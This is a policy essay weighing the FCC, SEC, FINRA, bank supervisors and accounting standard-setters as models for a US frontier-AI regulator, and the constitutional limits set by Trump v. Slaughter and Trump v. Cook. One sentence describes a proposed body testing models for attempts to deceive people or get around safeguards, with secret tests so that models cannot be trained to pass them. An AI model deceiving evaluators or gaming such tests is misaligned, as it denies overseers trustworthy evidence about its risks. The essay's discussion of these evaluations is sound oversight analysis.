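The FCC received more than 22 million public comments, then a record, before it repealed net neutrality in 2017. According to Arbel (2021), New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal. Common Dreams (2021) reported that marketing firms were supposed to recruit real supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all the firms made up the responses, producing 8.5 million fake comments. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fabrication.

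Some of the fake comments also supported net neutrality. A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The FCC was not open about the problem. Fortune (2018) quotes Jessica Rosenworcel, then a commissioner in the minority, accusing the agency of "hiding what it knows about the fraud".

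The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome. The Republican majority already opposed the rules, and the law requires an agency to answer important arguments, not to count supporters. But the fakes made the roughly four million real comments harder to find and let each side claim a level of public support it could not prove.

The industry campaign spent about 50 cents per comment. A language model can now write one for much less. Many of the fake comments in 2017 reused the same phrases, which helped researchers detect them, but a model can give each fake commenter a different style and story. An AI commission could verify commenters' identities, though this might deter developers' employees, who would have some of the most useful comments. It would be better to give no weight to the number of comments. The commission could read the comments for facts and arguments it had missed,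 and use random surveys or citizens' assemblies to find out what the public wants.

### Pressure on broadcasters

In January 2025, days before she stepped down as chair, Rosenworcel dismissed complaints about political coverage on stations owned by ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox. Her Republican successor, Brendan Carr, revived all but the Fox complaint. The CBS complaint accused *60 Minutes* of distorting the news by editing an interview with Kamala Harris. Trump had sued CBS over the same interview.

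CBS's owner, Paramount, was then trying to merge with the film company Skydance, and needed the FCC's consent to transfer its broadcasting licences. In July Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit. The FCC approved the merger by two votes to one about three weeks later. Skydance had promised to offer a range of political viewpoints, appoint an ombudsman to examine complaints of bias, and have no diversity programmes. Carr said that the lawsuit had played no part in the review, and welcomed the promises as a way to restore trust in the news. Anna Gomez, the Democrat who voted against the merger, said the government was imposing controls on a newsroom in breach of the First Amendment.

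The FCC had bargained over mergers before. In 2011 Comcast promised extra hours of local news to win approval for its takeover of NBCUniversal. But a promise about the amount of news does not require anyone to judge whether the news is fair.

In September 2025 Carr objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. He said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owns many ABC affiliates, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme, and ABC suspended it. Kimmel was back on ABC in less than a week. At the time, Nexstar was seeking the FCC's approval to buy another station owner, Tegna, for $6.2 billion. The FCC approved the purchase in March 2026.

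Carr argues in his defence that broadcasters, unlike cable channels and podcasts, use public airwaves without paying for them and accept a duty to serve the public interest in return. He said that ABC and the station owners had made their own business decisions, and denied having threatened anyone's licence. His critics replied that a regulator doesn't need to revoke a licence to put pressure on a company that needs his approval for a merger. The critics included Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee that oversees the FCC, who compared Carr's words to a gangster's threat.

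In January 2026 FCC staff warned television stations not to assume that talk shows were exempt from the equal-time rule, which requires a station that gives one candidate airtime to offer the same to opponents. Carr presented this as enforcing the law Congress had written. Critics noted that the FCC had treated such interviews as exempt since a 2006 decision about Jay Leno's show. In February Stephen Colbert put an interview with James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, on YouTube after CBS's lawyers warned him about the rule.

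Courts had little chance to test most of this. A company can appeal against a refusal, but it has little way to appeal against comments made in a podcast interview, and it is unlikely to challenge promises it made to get a merger approved. A developer waiting for permission to release a model would be in much the same position, since each week of delay could cost it a lot of money.

### The form, the statute and the people

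Some of these failures come from the commission form. A single administrator cannot split two to two, as the FCC did for much of Biden's term, or lose a quorum. The reversals on net neutrality came from changes of president, which affect single-headed agencies too. Between 2015 and 2024, the EPA, which has one head, issued limits on carbon emissions from power plants, repealed them and issued new ones as the presidency changed hands. Any agency that must invite public comments can receive fake ones, and officials also leave single-headed agencies for industry jobs.

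The statute explains more of the FCC's record. Congress left the agency to decide which parts of a telephone network rivals could lease and how to classify broadband, and companies litigated both questions for years. Congress also made broadcasting licences easy to renew, which gave their holders the security that Wheeler complains about. Clearer definitions would have prevented some of these lawsuits, whoever led the agency.

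Broadcasters came under pressure because the statute was vague and Carr, as chairman, was willing to use it. Pai had served the same president under the same public-interest standard, but when Trump suggested challenging NBC's licence in 2017, Pai said that the FCC could not revoke a licence because of the content of a particular newscast. Because the FCC is a commission, Gomez had a vote and a public platform for her objections in 2025, but she could not stop her colleagues.

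The FCC is also a weak test of independence. Brown and Candeub note that the Communications Act contains no provision on removing commissioners, so commissioners never had written protection against being fired without cause. In December 2025 Carr told a Senate committee that the FCC was not formally an independent agency. A commission whose members had such protection might have resisted the White House better, though the Supreme Court may no longer allow Congress to create one.

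## What do the regulators of finance offer as a model?

A bank, like a frontier developer, knows far more about its own risks than any official does, and its failure can hurt people who never dealt with it. American financial regulators have worked on that problem since the 1930s without settling on one answer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes companies publish information and punishes them for lying. Brokerage firms regulate themselves through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), under the SEC's supervision. Bank supervisors work inside the largest banks and give most of their orders in private. The AI regulator plan with the most industry support in 2026 copied FINRA.

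### Disclosure and the SEC

Congress created the SEC in 1934, the same year as the FCC, and gave it much the same structure: five commissioners, staggered five-year terms and no more than three members from one party. It regulates mainly by requiring disclosure, including from companies that want to sell shares to the public.

1. It files a registration statement describing its business, finances and main risks, with accounts that an outside auditor has checked.
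2. SEC staff may send questions, and the company revises the statement until they have no more.
3. The SEC lets the sale go ahead. It does not judge whether the shares are worth buying.
4. The company then files quarterly and annual reports, and usually has four business days to disclose a major event.

If SEC staff suspect a lie, the commission can authorise them to subpoena records, and the commissioners vote on whether to bring a case. The SEC can seek fines, the return of illegal profits and bans on serving as a director, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. A company can fight the case in court, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* it has had the right to a jury when the SEC seeks fines for fraud. Congress sets the agency's budget, recently around $2 billion a year, and fees on securities trading offset the cost.

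Anthropic came fully under these rules when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It must now warn investors about serious threats to its business, which is different from warning the public about dangers from its models. If a model gave someone a little help with growing a pathogen, that might not matter to investors until victims sued the company. California and New York require developers to disclose their safety practices, but a developer can meet much of what they require by honestly describing a weak safety programme and following it.

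The SEC's best-known failure is not detecting Bernard Madoff's fraud. Madoff told clients he was trading shares and options for them, but he was paying old clients with new clients' money. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992 and had carried out two investigations and three examinations without uncovering the scheme. In 2005 a financial analyst, Harry Markopolos, sent SEC staff a long memo explaining why Madoff's returns were implausible. The next year Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that holds records of share ownership. He later said he had expected to be caught within days, but nobody checked whether the shares existed. He confessed in December 2008, when clients were asking for more money than he had. They had lost more than $17 billion of the money they had invested.

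The SEC had the powers it needed to catch Bernard Madoff. But its staff relied on documents that Madoff supplied, and too few of them understood options trading well enough to see that Harry Markopolos's warnings about him were right. An AI regulator that only read developers' own test results could make the same mistake. It would have to run some tests itself, on the model that customers use, and employ people who could recognise a good technical tip from an outsider.

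### Self-regulation under the SEC

Congress first allowed brokers to police themselves under federal supervision in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. A brokerage firm that wants to trade securities has to join FINRA, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees supply nearly all of its budget of about $1.3 billion.

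FINRA sends major rule changes to the SEC, which takes public comments and then approves or rejects them, often within a few months. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations. They can seek fines, compensation for customers, suspension, or a permanent ban from the business. A firm or broker who loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

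The obvious worry is that FINRA will be lenient with its members because they fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects complaints from close observers. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG is hardly neutral, since it advises lawyers in securities disputes, but it is still difficult to explain why FINRA restricted no firms at all.

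In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor both owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated its dealers, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that for many leading shares the dealers almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the dealers properly, and made it give the public more say on its board. Today FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

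FINRA also failed to catch Madoff. It examined his brokerage firm but had no authority over the investment advice business where he ran the fraud. An AI oversight body that could regulate only models on sale to the public would have a similar gap, because a developer can use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

### Examiners inside the bank

A bank needs a government charter or an equivalent approval before it can open, and that approval subjects it to supervision. The main federal supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury bureau with one head. Each of the largest banks has a dedicated team of examiners who work on it all year, often from offices inside the bank.

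The examiners can read almost anything, including board papers and the bank's own estimates of its losses, and they rate the bank on factors such as its management and ready cash. When they find a weakness, they tell the bank in writing to fix it, usually by a deadline. If it doesn't, they can escalate to a private agreement, and then to a formal order that a court can enforce. A formal order can stop an activity, and supervisors can also fine the bank or remove its executives.

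Banks can appeal ratings and findings within the agency and challenge a formal order in a federal appeals court, but they rarely do either because they need the same officials' approval for mergers and other plans. The Comptroller's office is funded by fees from banks, and the Federal Reserve gets most of its money from its investments, so neither depends on Congress for annual funding.

This design suits frontier AI because examiners would see a model during training, when a developer can still change it cheaply, and could read the sort of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment without revealing it to competitors. The SAFE AI Act, one of the bills before Congress, would similarly place evaluators with developers. But bank supervision is also secret by law. A bank may not publish its rating, and the public usually learns only after a disaster what the examiners knew.

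Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and they were trying to take out another $100 billion the next day when regulators closed the bank. The Federal Reserve's review, which Michael Barr led and published that April, found that supervisors had seen many of the problems. The bank had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to make it improve its risk management, but the bank failed before they delivered it. Barr partly blamed a policy change after 2018, which he thought had made staff less assertive.

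Unlike Madoff's investigators, who never learned the truth, the Silicon Valley Bank examiners knew a good deal of it but moved too slowly. One remedy is to make action automatic, so that it doesn't depend on officials' willingness to act. Congress did that for banks in 1991 by requiring supervisors to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank did not trigger this requirement because its capital figures left out most of the losses on its bonds, so it appeared to have plenty of capital until the week it collapsed. An AI law that forced a pause when a model exceeded a certain test score would likewise depend on choosing the right test.

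### Writing the standard, and nothing else

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) offers an alternative to an AI agency: the body that sets accounting rules, which doesn't inspect or punish anyone. Accounting bodies set up an international committee in London in 1973, and for about 25 years it was, in his word, a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the accountants made the standard-setting board independent of the industry, which had been paying for it. Board members worked full-time, had to cut ties with their firms, and were paid by a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC, gained a veto over who could join the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. The United States has its own board, the Financial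 Accounting Standards Board, with much the same design. Since 2002 American listed companies have had to pay fees to support it, so they cannot withhold funding when they dislike a rule.

Gadinis thinks AI developers already have most of the other parts. They publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release. They lack a common written standard and independent auditors to check each developer against it. The White House accord makes the lack of a standard more awkward, because its signatories have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 without agreeing on what the auditors should check.

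He prefers a private board because the president can now dismiss the heads of every federal regulator except the Federal Reserve. But he also says that the accountants reformed their club only after the SEC refused to recognise its rules. The SEC had this leverage because it decides which accounting rules companies may use when they sell shares in the United States. Nobody has comparable power over the sale of AI models, so a board of AI experts might remain a club for a long time.

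The reformed board also gave in to pressure. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European governments wanted to let banks keep some losses out of their accounts. The European Commission threatened to override the standard, and the board changed it within days, without its usual public consultation. A good standard also doesn't guarantee a good auditor. Madoff's auditor was a tiny firm with one active accountant, who later pleaded guilty to fraud.

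### The Hassabis plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which made FINRA a popular model in AI policy. The paper proposes a Standards Body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, who publish their models for others to use and alter.

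The Standards Body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. It would test those models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. Where national security is involved, it would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories. At first developers would help design the tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every three months.

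Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. That is the same maximum as in the president's June order, though Kahn describes the proposed period as at least 30 days. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This would in effect be licensing, but it might start years later, and Hassabis gives no date or measure for deciding that the tests work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs the safety non-profit LawZero, told Kahn's readers that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary submission but wanted a precise route to compulsory rules, as well as independent audits.

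The plan's most unusual power is to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Axios' interview with Hassabis, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), leads with this power. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would risk breaking antitrust law, so they would need the government's protection. Hassabis says the body could coordinate a slowdown "if deemed necessary" but doesn't say who would decide that.

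Several of his rivals liked the idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation. Critics noticed that much of the support came from the industry itself, and Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called the idea a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry that meant to race ahead regardless of the harm.

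### What happened to the Treasury's version

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal. According to the version of the article in Claims Journal, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the proposal and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would let Silicon Valley and Wall Street, which feared AI-assisted hacking, help set the safety standards. Bloomberg could not establish which tests the plan would require, who would pay, or what the supervising agency would do. It described the plan as consistent with the voluntary reviews in the June order.

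Bloomberg's sources said the SEC would supervise the new body, but Gadinis wrote in September that it would report to a Treasury official. The SEC is better supported, at least for the July proposal, because Bloomberg relied on people who knew the plan, while Gadinis mentioned the Treasury in passing and gave no source. Kahn and Thomas also name the SEC, but they were repeating Bloomberg. A later draft may have moved supervision to the Treasury, but no published text confirms either supervisor.

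Neither version has been created. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order creating a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers. By 28 August, progress had reportedly stopped (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). In mid-September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Days later, he promised an "AI Force" and said he would not hinder the industry in any way (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). On 25 September, he ruled out making Bessent, the plan's best-placed supporter, his AI czar, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026).

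The White House accord and the SI Force followed. The government still reviews models under the framework it completed in August but had not published by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The industry has gone ahead with its own unsupervised Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

### Conditions for a FINRA for AI

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy broadly support the idea but set demanding conditions for it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, they worry most about funding. They compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to grade their bonds before the 2008 crisis. They don't think a majority of public governors is enough, because those governors' interests can shift over time.

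They would therefore split the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, so that no AI company could influence what "safe" meant. The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, for instance RAND, a research organisation that can handle classified work, together with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. The companies would also have to commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw one or the other.

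Some of the conditions that Nguyen and her co-authors set have no equivalent in finance. A body that tested every frontier model before release would discover national secrets, which FINRA's examiners do not, and foreign spies would want to infiltrate it. Nguyen and her co-authors want the body to start with clear rules about which results are public, which only the developer sees, and which are classified. They also want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. Because testing methods are still immature, they would have the body certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than declare a particular model safe on a particular day.

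In two essays for Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, Thomas describes in more detail how the oversight would work. He changed his mind on several points between April and July 2026.

| Question | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises? | A new federal agency | An enlarged CAISI, separated from its parent standards institute |
| Who holds the industry's seats? | Every member company has one | Members elect representatives |
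| Who pays? | The AI developers | Companies that sell computing power, who pass the cost on |

The last two changes put more distance between the body and any single developer. In the July essay, Thomas also wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three, and each new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. He expects this threat to keep the industry from writing one set of rules and then stopping.

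The body's staff would examine how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models for internal use would also need to pass the safety tests. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. Good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year. Thomas concedes that Congress could let a public regulator pay that much and skip the usual rulemaking timetable, but argues that in practice it allows neither.

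He argues that the private board also restores some of the independence that federal commissions have lost, because the president cannot dismiss its members. The courts might not accept so powerful a private board. Even if they did, its independence would only let it refuse to write bad rules, since a supervisor under the president's control could still veto good ones. Choosing CAISI as the supervisor makes this a practical concern. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had dropped its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

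Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory. Kahn says only the SEC has explicit power to supervise self-regulatory organisations, but Thomas lists others in futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, each with its own legal basis. He suggests that until Congress acts, the president could sponsor a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act and favour its members in government contracts.

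### A dozen members instead of 3,000

FINRA's members range from Wall Street banks to two-person firms, and no single member can dictate the rules. A similar body for AI might have a dozen members, several of them among the richest companies in the world. Opponents fear that its members would write rules to suit themselves, either by keeping the rules weak or by making compliance too expensive for newcomers.

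Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power but argues that it also makes supervision easier. SEC officials struggle to follow the rule changes of many organisations, and Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, but a supervisor could watch 12 AI developers closely. He doubts that compliance costs would keep anyone out of a business that already requires billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Rivals would also want each other inspected, because each rule costs some companies more than others.

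The reply is convincing about detecting violations but weaker about who writes the rules. Rivals will press for enforcement when one of them gains an advantage by cheating, but they have little reason to complain about a lax rule that saves them all money. The Nasdaq dealers competed every day and still kept to a pricing habit that cost their customers dearly, and two outside economists exposed it. Computing costs are also a poor guide to who might be shut out in future, since a university or a small company may find a cheaper way to train a capable model. Thomas sees this risk and would let the supervisor, not the members, decide which companies the rules cover.

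Much therefore depends on the supervisor and the independent governors, and on whether they can get information the members have not selected. A self-regulatory body would save the government money and bring in scarce expertise, but it would still need a capable public agency above it. A country that could build such an agency could also have it do some of the testing.

### The FCC and the financial regulators compared

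The financial regulators are better than the FCC in some ways and worse in others. Bank supervisors have the strongest combination of steady funding, inside knowledge and power to intervene, but they still did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank's failure. FINRA can change its rules fastest but depends most on the firms it regulates. Outsiders can see and challenge more of what the FCC and the SEC do.

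| | FCC | SEC | FINRA | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Five members; no written protection from dismissal | Five members; no written protection from dismissal | Private board with a public majority; the SEC approves its rules | Federal Reserve governors have 14-year terms and for-cause protection; the Comptroller answers to the president |
| **Funding** | Industry fees, within limits Congress sets each year | Annual budget from Congress, offset by trading fees | Mostly members' fees | Bank fees and the Federal Reserve's own income; no annual vote |
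| **Expertise** | Engineers, lawyers and economists; private laboratories test devices | Mostly lawyers, accountants and economists; missed Madoff | Staff on market pay who know the industry | Examiners with continuous access to the largest banks |
| **Speed** | Often slow on major rules; quick on routine certification | Often slow on major rules; can suspend trading in a share at once | Months for major rules; minor changes take effect immediately | Can act within days, but spent over seven months on one agreement with Silicon Valley Bank |
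| **Power to stop a product** | Yes, by refusing a licence or certification | Can block a share sale over misleading information, not because the shares are risky | Can suspend or expel firms and ban brokers | Yes, by ordering a bank to stop an activity |

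## Can US law still support an independent commission?

Congress can still create a five-member AI commission with staggered terms, but it probably can no longer stop the president from dismissing the members at will. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect commissioners from being dismissed at will. Other recent rulings limit how a commission could write rules, impose fines and rely on private bodies, though careful drafting could satisfy most of these limits.

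### The 1935 decision

William Humphrey was a conservative member of the FTC who had called his own agency "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury". President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to resign and, when he refused, fired him two years into a seven-year term. The law let presidents remove FTC commissioners only for cause, but Roosevelt's one-line letter gave none. Humphrey died soon afterwards, so the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary.

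The executor had to overcome a precedent only nine years old, *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft, himself a former president, had held in that case that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. He had also written in sweeping terms about the president's control over everyone who executes the laws. In Humphrey's case, the justices unanimously decided that the FTC was different. They reasoned that it helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and helped the courts by judging complaints of unfair competition. They called this work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" instead of executive, and concluded that Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss the people who did it.

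Congress later created many more commissions with the same protection. It may have given them broader powers than it would have trusted a president with.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. A district court ordered Slaughter's reinstatement because *Humphrey's Executor* had also concerned the FTC, but on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three.

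Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. On his reading, officers who help execute the laws use the president's power, not their own, so the president must be able to dismiss them. Otherwise voters could not hold the president responsible for what those officers do. Roberts found support in a 1789 debate, when the First Congress created the first government departments and accepted that the president could dismiss the officials who led them.

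The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and decides cases against them, and sues in federal court for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. Roberts classed all of these as executive powers, so in his view the 1935 reasoning no longer fitted the agency, if it ever had. He also doubted that protecting commissioners from dismissal makes them neutral experts, and argued that those who are free of the president often become more dependent on Congress.

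Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision in building the modern government. She agreed that officials should answer to the president but thought that stability and impartial administration are also constitutional values, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance the three. The old arrangement gave the president plenty of influence, because he chose the FTC's chair, shaped its budget and could dismiss commissioners for neglecting their duties.

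Sotomayor warned that a commission's other features become much less effective if its members are not protected from dismissal. A president can get around a limit on members from one party by firing everyone from the other, and could even fire everyone except the chair.

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but disliked part of the result. Congress had given commissions the power to write rules and judge disputes, assuming they would be somewhat independent, and now the president controls those powers too. Gorsuch imagined a company out of favour with the White House that fends off an FCC investigation, then faces a hostile FTC rule, and is then prosecuted for a new offence created by the SEC. Anthropic may have been in a similar position in 2026, when it faced both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

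He also described a ratchet in which Congress can give the president a power by a simple majority, but needs two-thirds of both houses to take it back if the president vetoes the bill. If Congress gave an AI commission the power to block models, it would in practice be giving that power to every later president as well.

### What remains of an FCC-style body

The decision formally covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar removal protections at other agencies as being on "precarious legal footing". An AI commission of the kind Sunstein proposes would write rules, investigate developers and seek penalties, the same powers that decided the FTC's case. A court would almost certainly strike down a clause protecting its members from removal without cause.

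If the Supreme Court struck down the limits on the president's power to remove commissioners, the rest of the law would probably survive. When the Court finds a removal clause invalid, it usually strikes only that clause and leaves the agency and its powers in place. The president would then control a commission that Congress had designed to be independent. Congress could guard against this by providing that the commission's strongest powers lapse if a court strikes down the removal limits.

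The FCC's statute has no clause protecting commissioners from removal. Congress created the agency in 1934, when Taft's opinion still suggested that such protection was unconstitutional, and never added it later. For decades people treated the members of agencies without such a clause as protected anyway. In a 2010 case the Supreme Court assumed that SEC commissioners were protected, although their statute has no such clause either. Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that the lack of a clause had generally not prevented independence "until today".

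The FCC's leaders had stopped claiming independence before the ruling. In December 2025, Carr told senators that the agency was not independent because its commissioners lacked legal protection from removal, and the FCC deleted the word "independent" from its website's description of the agency the same day. An AI law that copied the FCC's statute would be valid on this point because it would contain no such protection for a court to strike down, but its commissioners would have only as much independence as the president allowed.

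Presidents can also control a commission's rules before they are issued. Since 1981 a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, has reviewed major draft rules from ordinary executive agencies. Independent commissions remained "outside the ordinary chain of presidential accountability" (*Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). In February 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14215 required them to submit their significant draft rules to that office too, and barred their staff from adopting legal interpretations that contradict the president's or the attorney general's. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy, but not its supervision of banks.

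Under the order, an AI commission would have to send the White House a draft rule on model testing before publishing it. *A Federal AI Authority*, part of Poulos's campaign for Congress in Massachusetts, proposes exempting the regulator's rules and enforcement decisions from White House review. Congress could write that exemption into law, but it would be hard to make work because a president could dismiss commissioners who refused to show him their drafts.

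Even the commission's staff might have less job security. The justices did not decide whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officers whom an agency's leaders appoint. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the civil service, although older precedents still protect many federal workers. Separately, the administration had already moved in 2026 to remove the usual protection against dismissal from tens of thousands more posts that it classed as involving policy. If the commission's engineers held such posts, they could be dismissed more easily after reporting that a politically favoured model had failed its tests.

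### Could an AI commission use the Federal Reserve's exception?

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court kept the Federal Reserve's protection, under which a president may dismiss a governor only for cause. The case arose after Trump tried in August 2025 to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The justices voted five to four to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because the president had not given her proper notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Roberts traced the Federal Reserve's independence to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept free of presidential control because they feared political meddling with money.

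A footnote in *Cook* all but rules out using this exception to give the Federal Reserve authority over AI. The justices refused to suggest that Congress could add powers "attenuated from monetary policy", and testing whether a model helps someone make a pathogen is unrelated to monetary policy. The Federal Reserve can still examine how banks use AI as part of its existing supervision.

Supporters could instead argue that AI safety resembles monetary policy. A president facing an election may be tempted to cut interest rates and leave his successor with the inflation, and may be equally tempted to approve a risky model that promises quick economic growth. The majority in *Cook* said that the tradition of an independent central bank need not stay "trapped in amber", and Sotomayor asked in *Slaughter* why its logic should apply only to bodies that influence monetary policy.

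This argument has weak historical support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the justices might look for founding-era precedents when they consider other agencies. AI has no obvious one. The nearest early example of federal control over a dangerous technology is probably an 1838 steamboat law under which federal judges appointed boiler inspectors. It came half a century after the Constitution and created no independent regulator.

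The votes also weigh against an AI commission. Three of the five justices in the *Cook* majority had dissented in *Slaughter*, and only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities. Unless another justice changed sides, an AI commission would need both of their votes. Kavanaugh wrote in *Cook* that he saw no good reason to unsettle a question that had "long been settled". A new AI commission would have no long-settled status to preserve, so its chance of sharing the exception is slight.

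### Three responses

Sunstein draws the most cautious conclusion from the ruling. He considers it "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress can create the independent commission he wants. As a fallback, he suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, and it would not carry over to the next president. Even so, a president who had made it might find it politically harder to fire a commissioner who had just refused to approve a model.

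Gadinis would have his private board set the standards, so that the president could not dismiss the people who set them. He notes that the heads of several developers say they want rules but fear the regulator.

Other proposals would partly make up for the lost protection. The Congressional Research Service lists options such as supermajority votes, and Poulos would rely on dedicated funding, binding standards for decisions and a parallel set of state regulators. The state regulators could be more independent than any federal substitute because the *Slaughter* ruling concerns only the federal executive. California, for example, could protect its AI commissioners from removal by its governor if its constitution allowed it and Congress did not pre-empt the state's law.

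Sunstein's reading of the law is hard to fault, but a regulator that the president controls can still be useful. Presidents have always been able to fire the heads of the FDA and the EPA. A president can fire an official who refuses to approve a product, but a court can overturn a later approval if the agency ignored its own evidence. Courts help less when a president wants the agency to do nothing, because they rarely order an agency to investigate.

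Roberts also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own work, as long as they do not exercise executive power. An AI office modelled on the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could investigate developers and publish its findings, but it could not write binding rules or punish anyone.

### How precisely must Congress write the law?

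The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, so Congress cannot let an agency regulate however the agency likes. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a policy for the agency to follow and some boundaries. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Opponents argued that Congress had let the FCC charge companies as much as it liked. The Supreme Court upheld the fund by six votes to three. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, reasoned that the law limited the FCC to raising a "sufficient" amount and specified whom the money should help and which kinds of service it should pay for.

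A law that told an AI commission to prevent mass-casualty attacks and large cyberattacks would easily pass this test. The FCC's broad public-interest standard has survived since the NBC case of 1943, but such a broad standard would be riskier for a new agency because the three dissenters in *Consumers' Research* wanted stricter limits. One of them, Gorsuch, argued in a *Slaughter* opinion that no other justice joined that the limits matter more now that the president controls the commissions.

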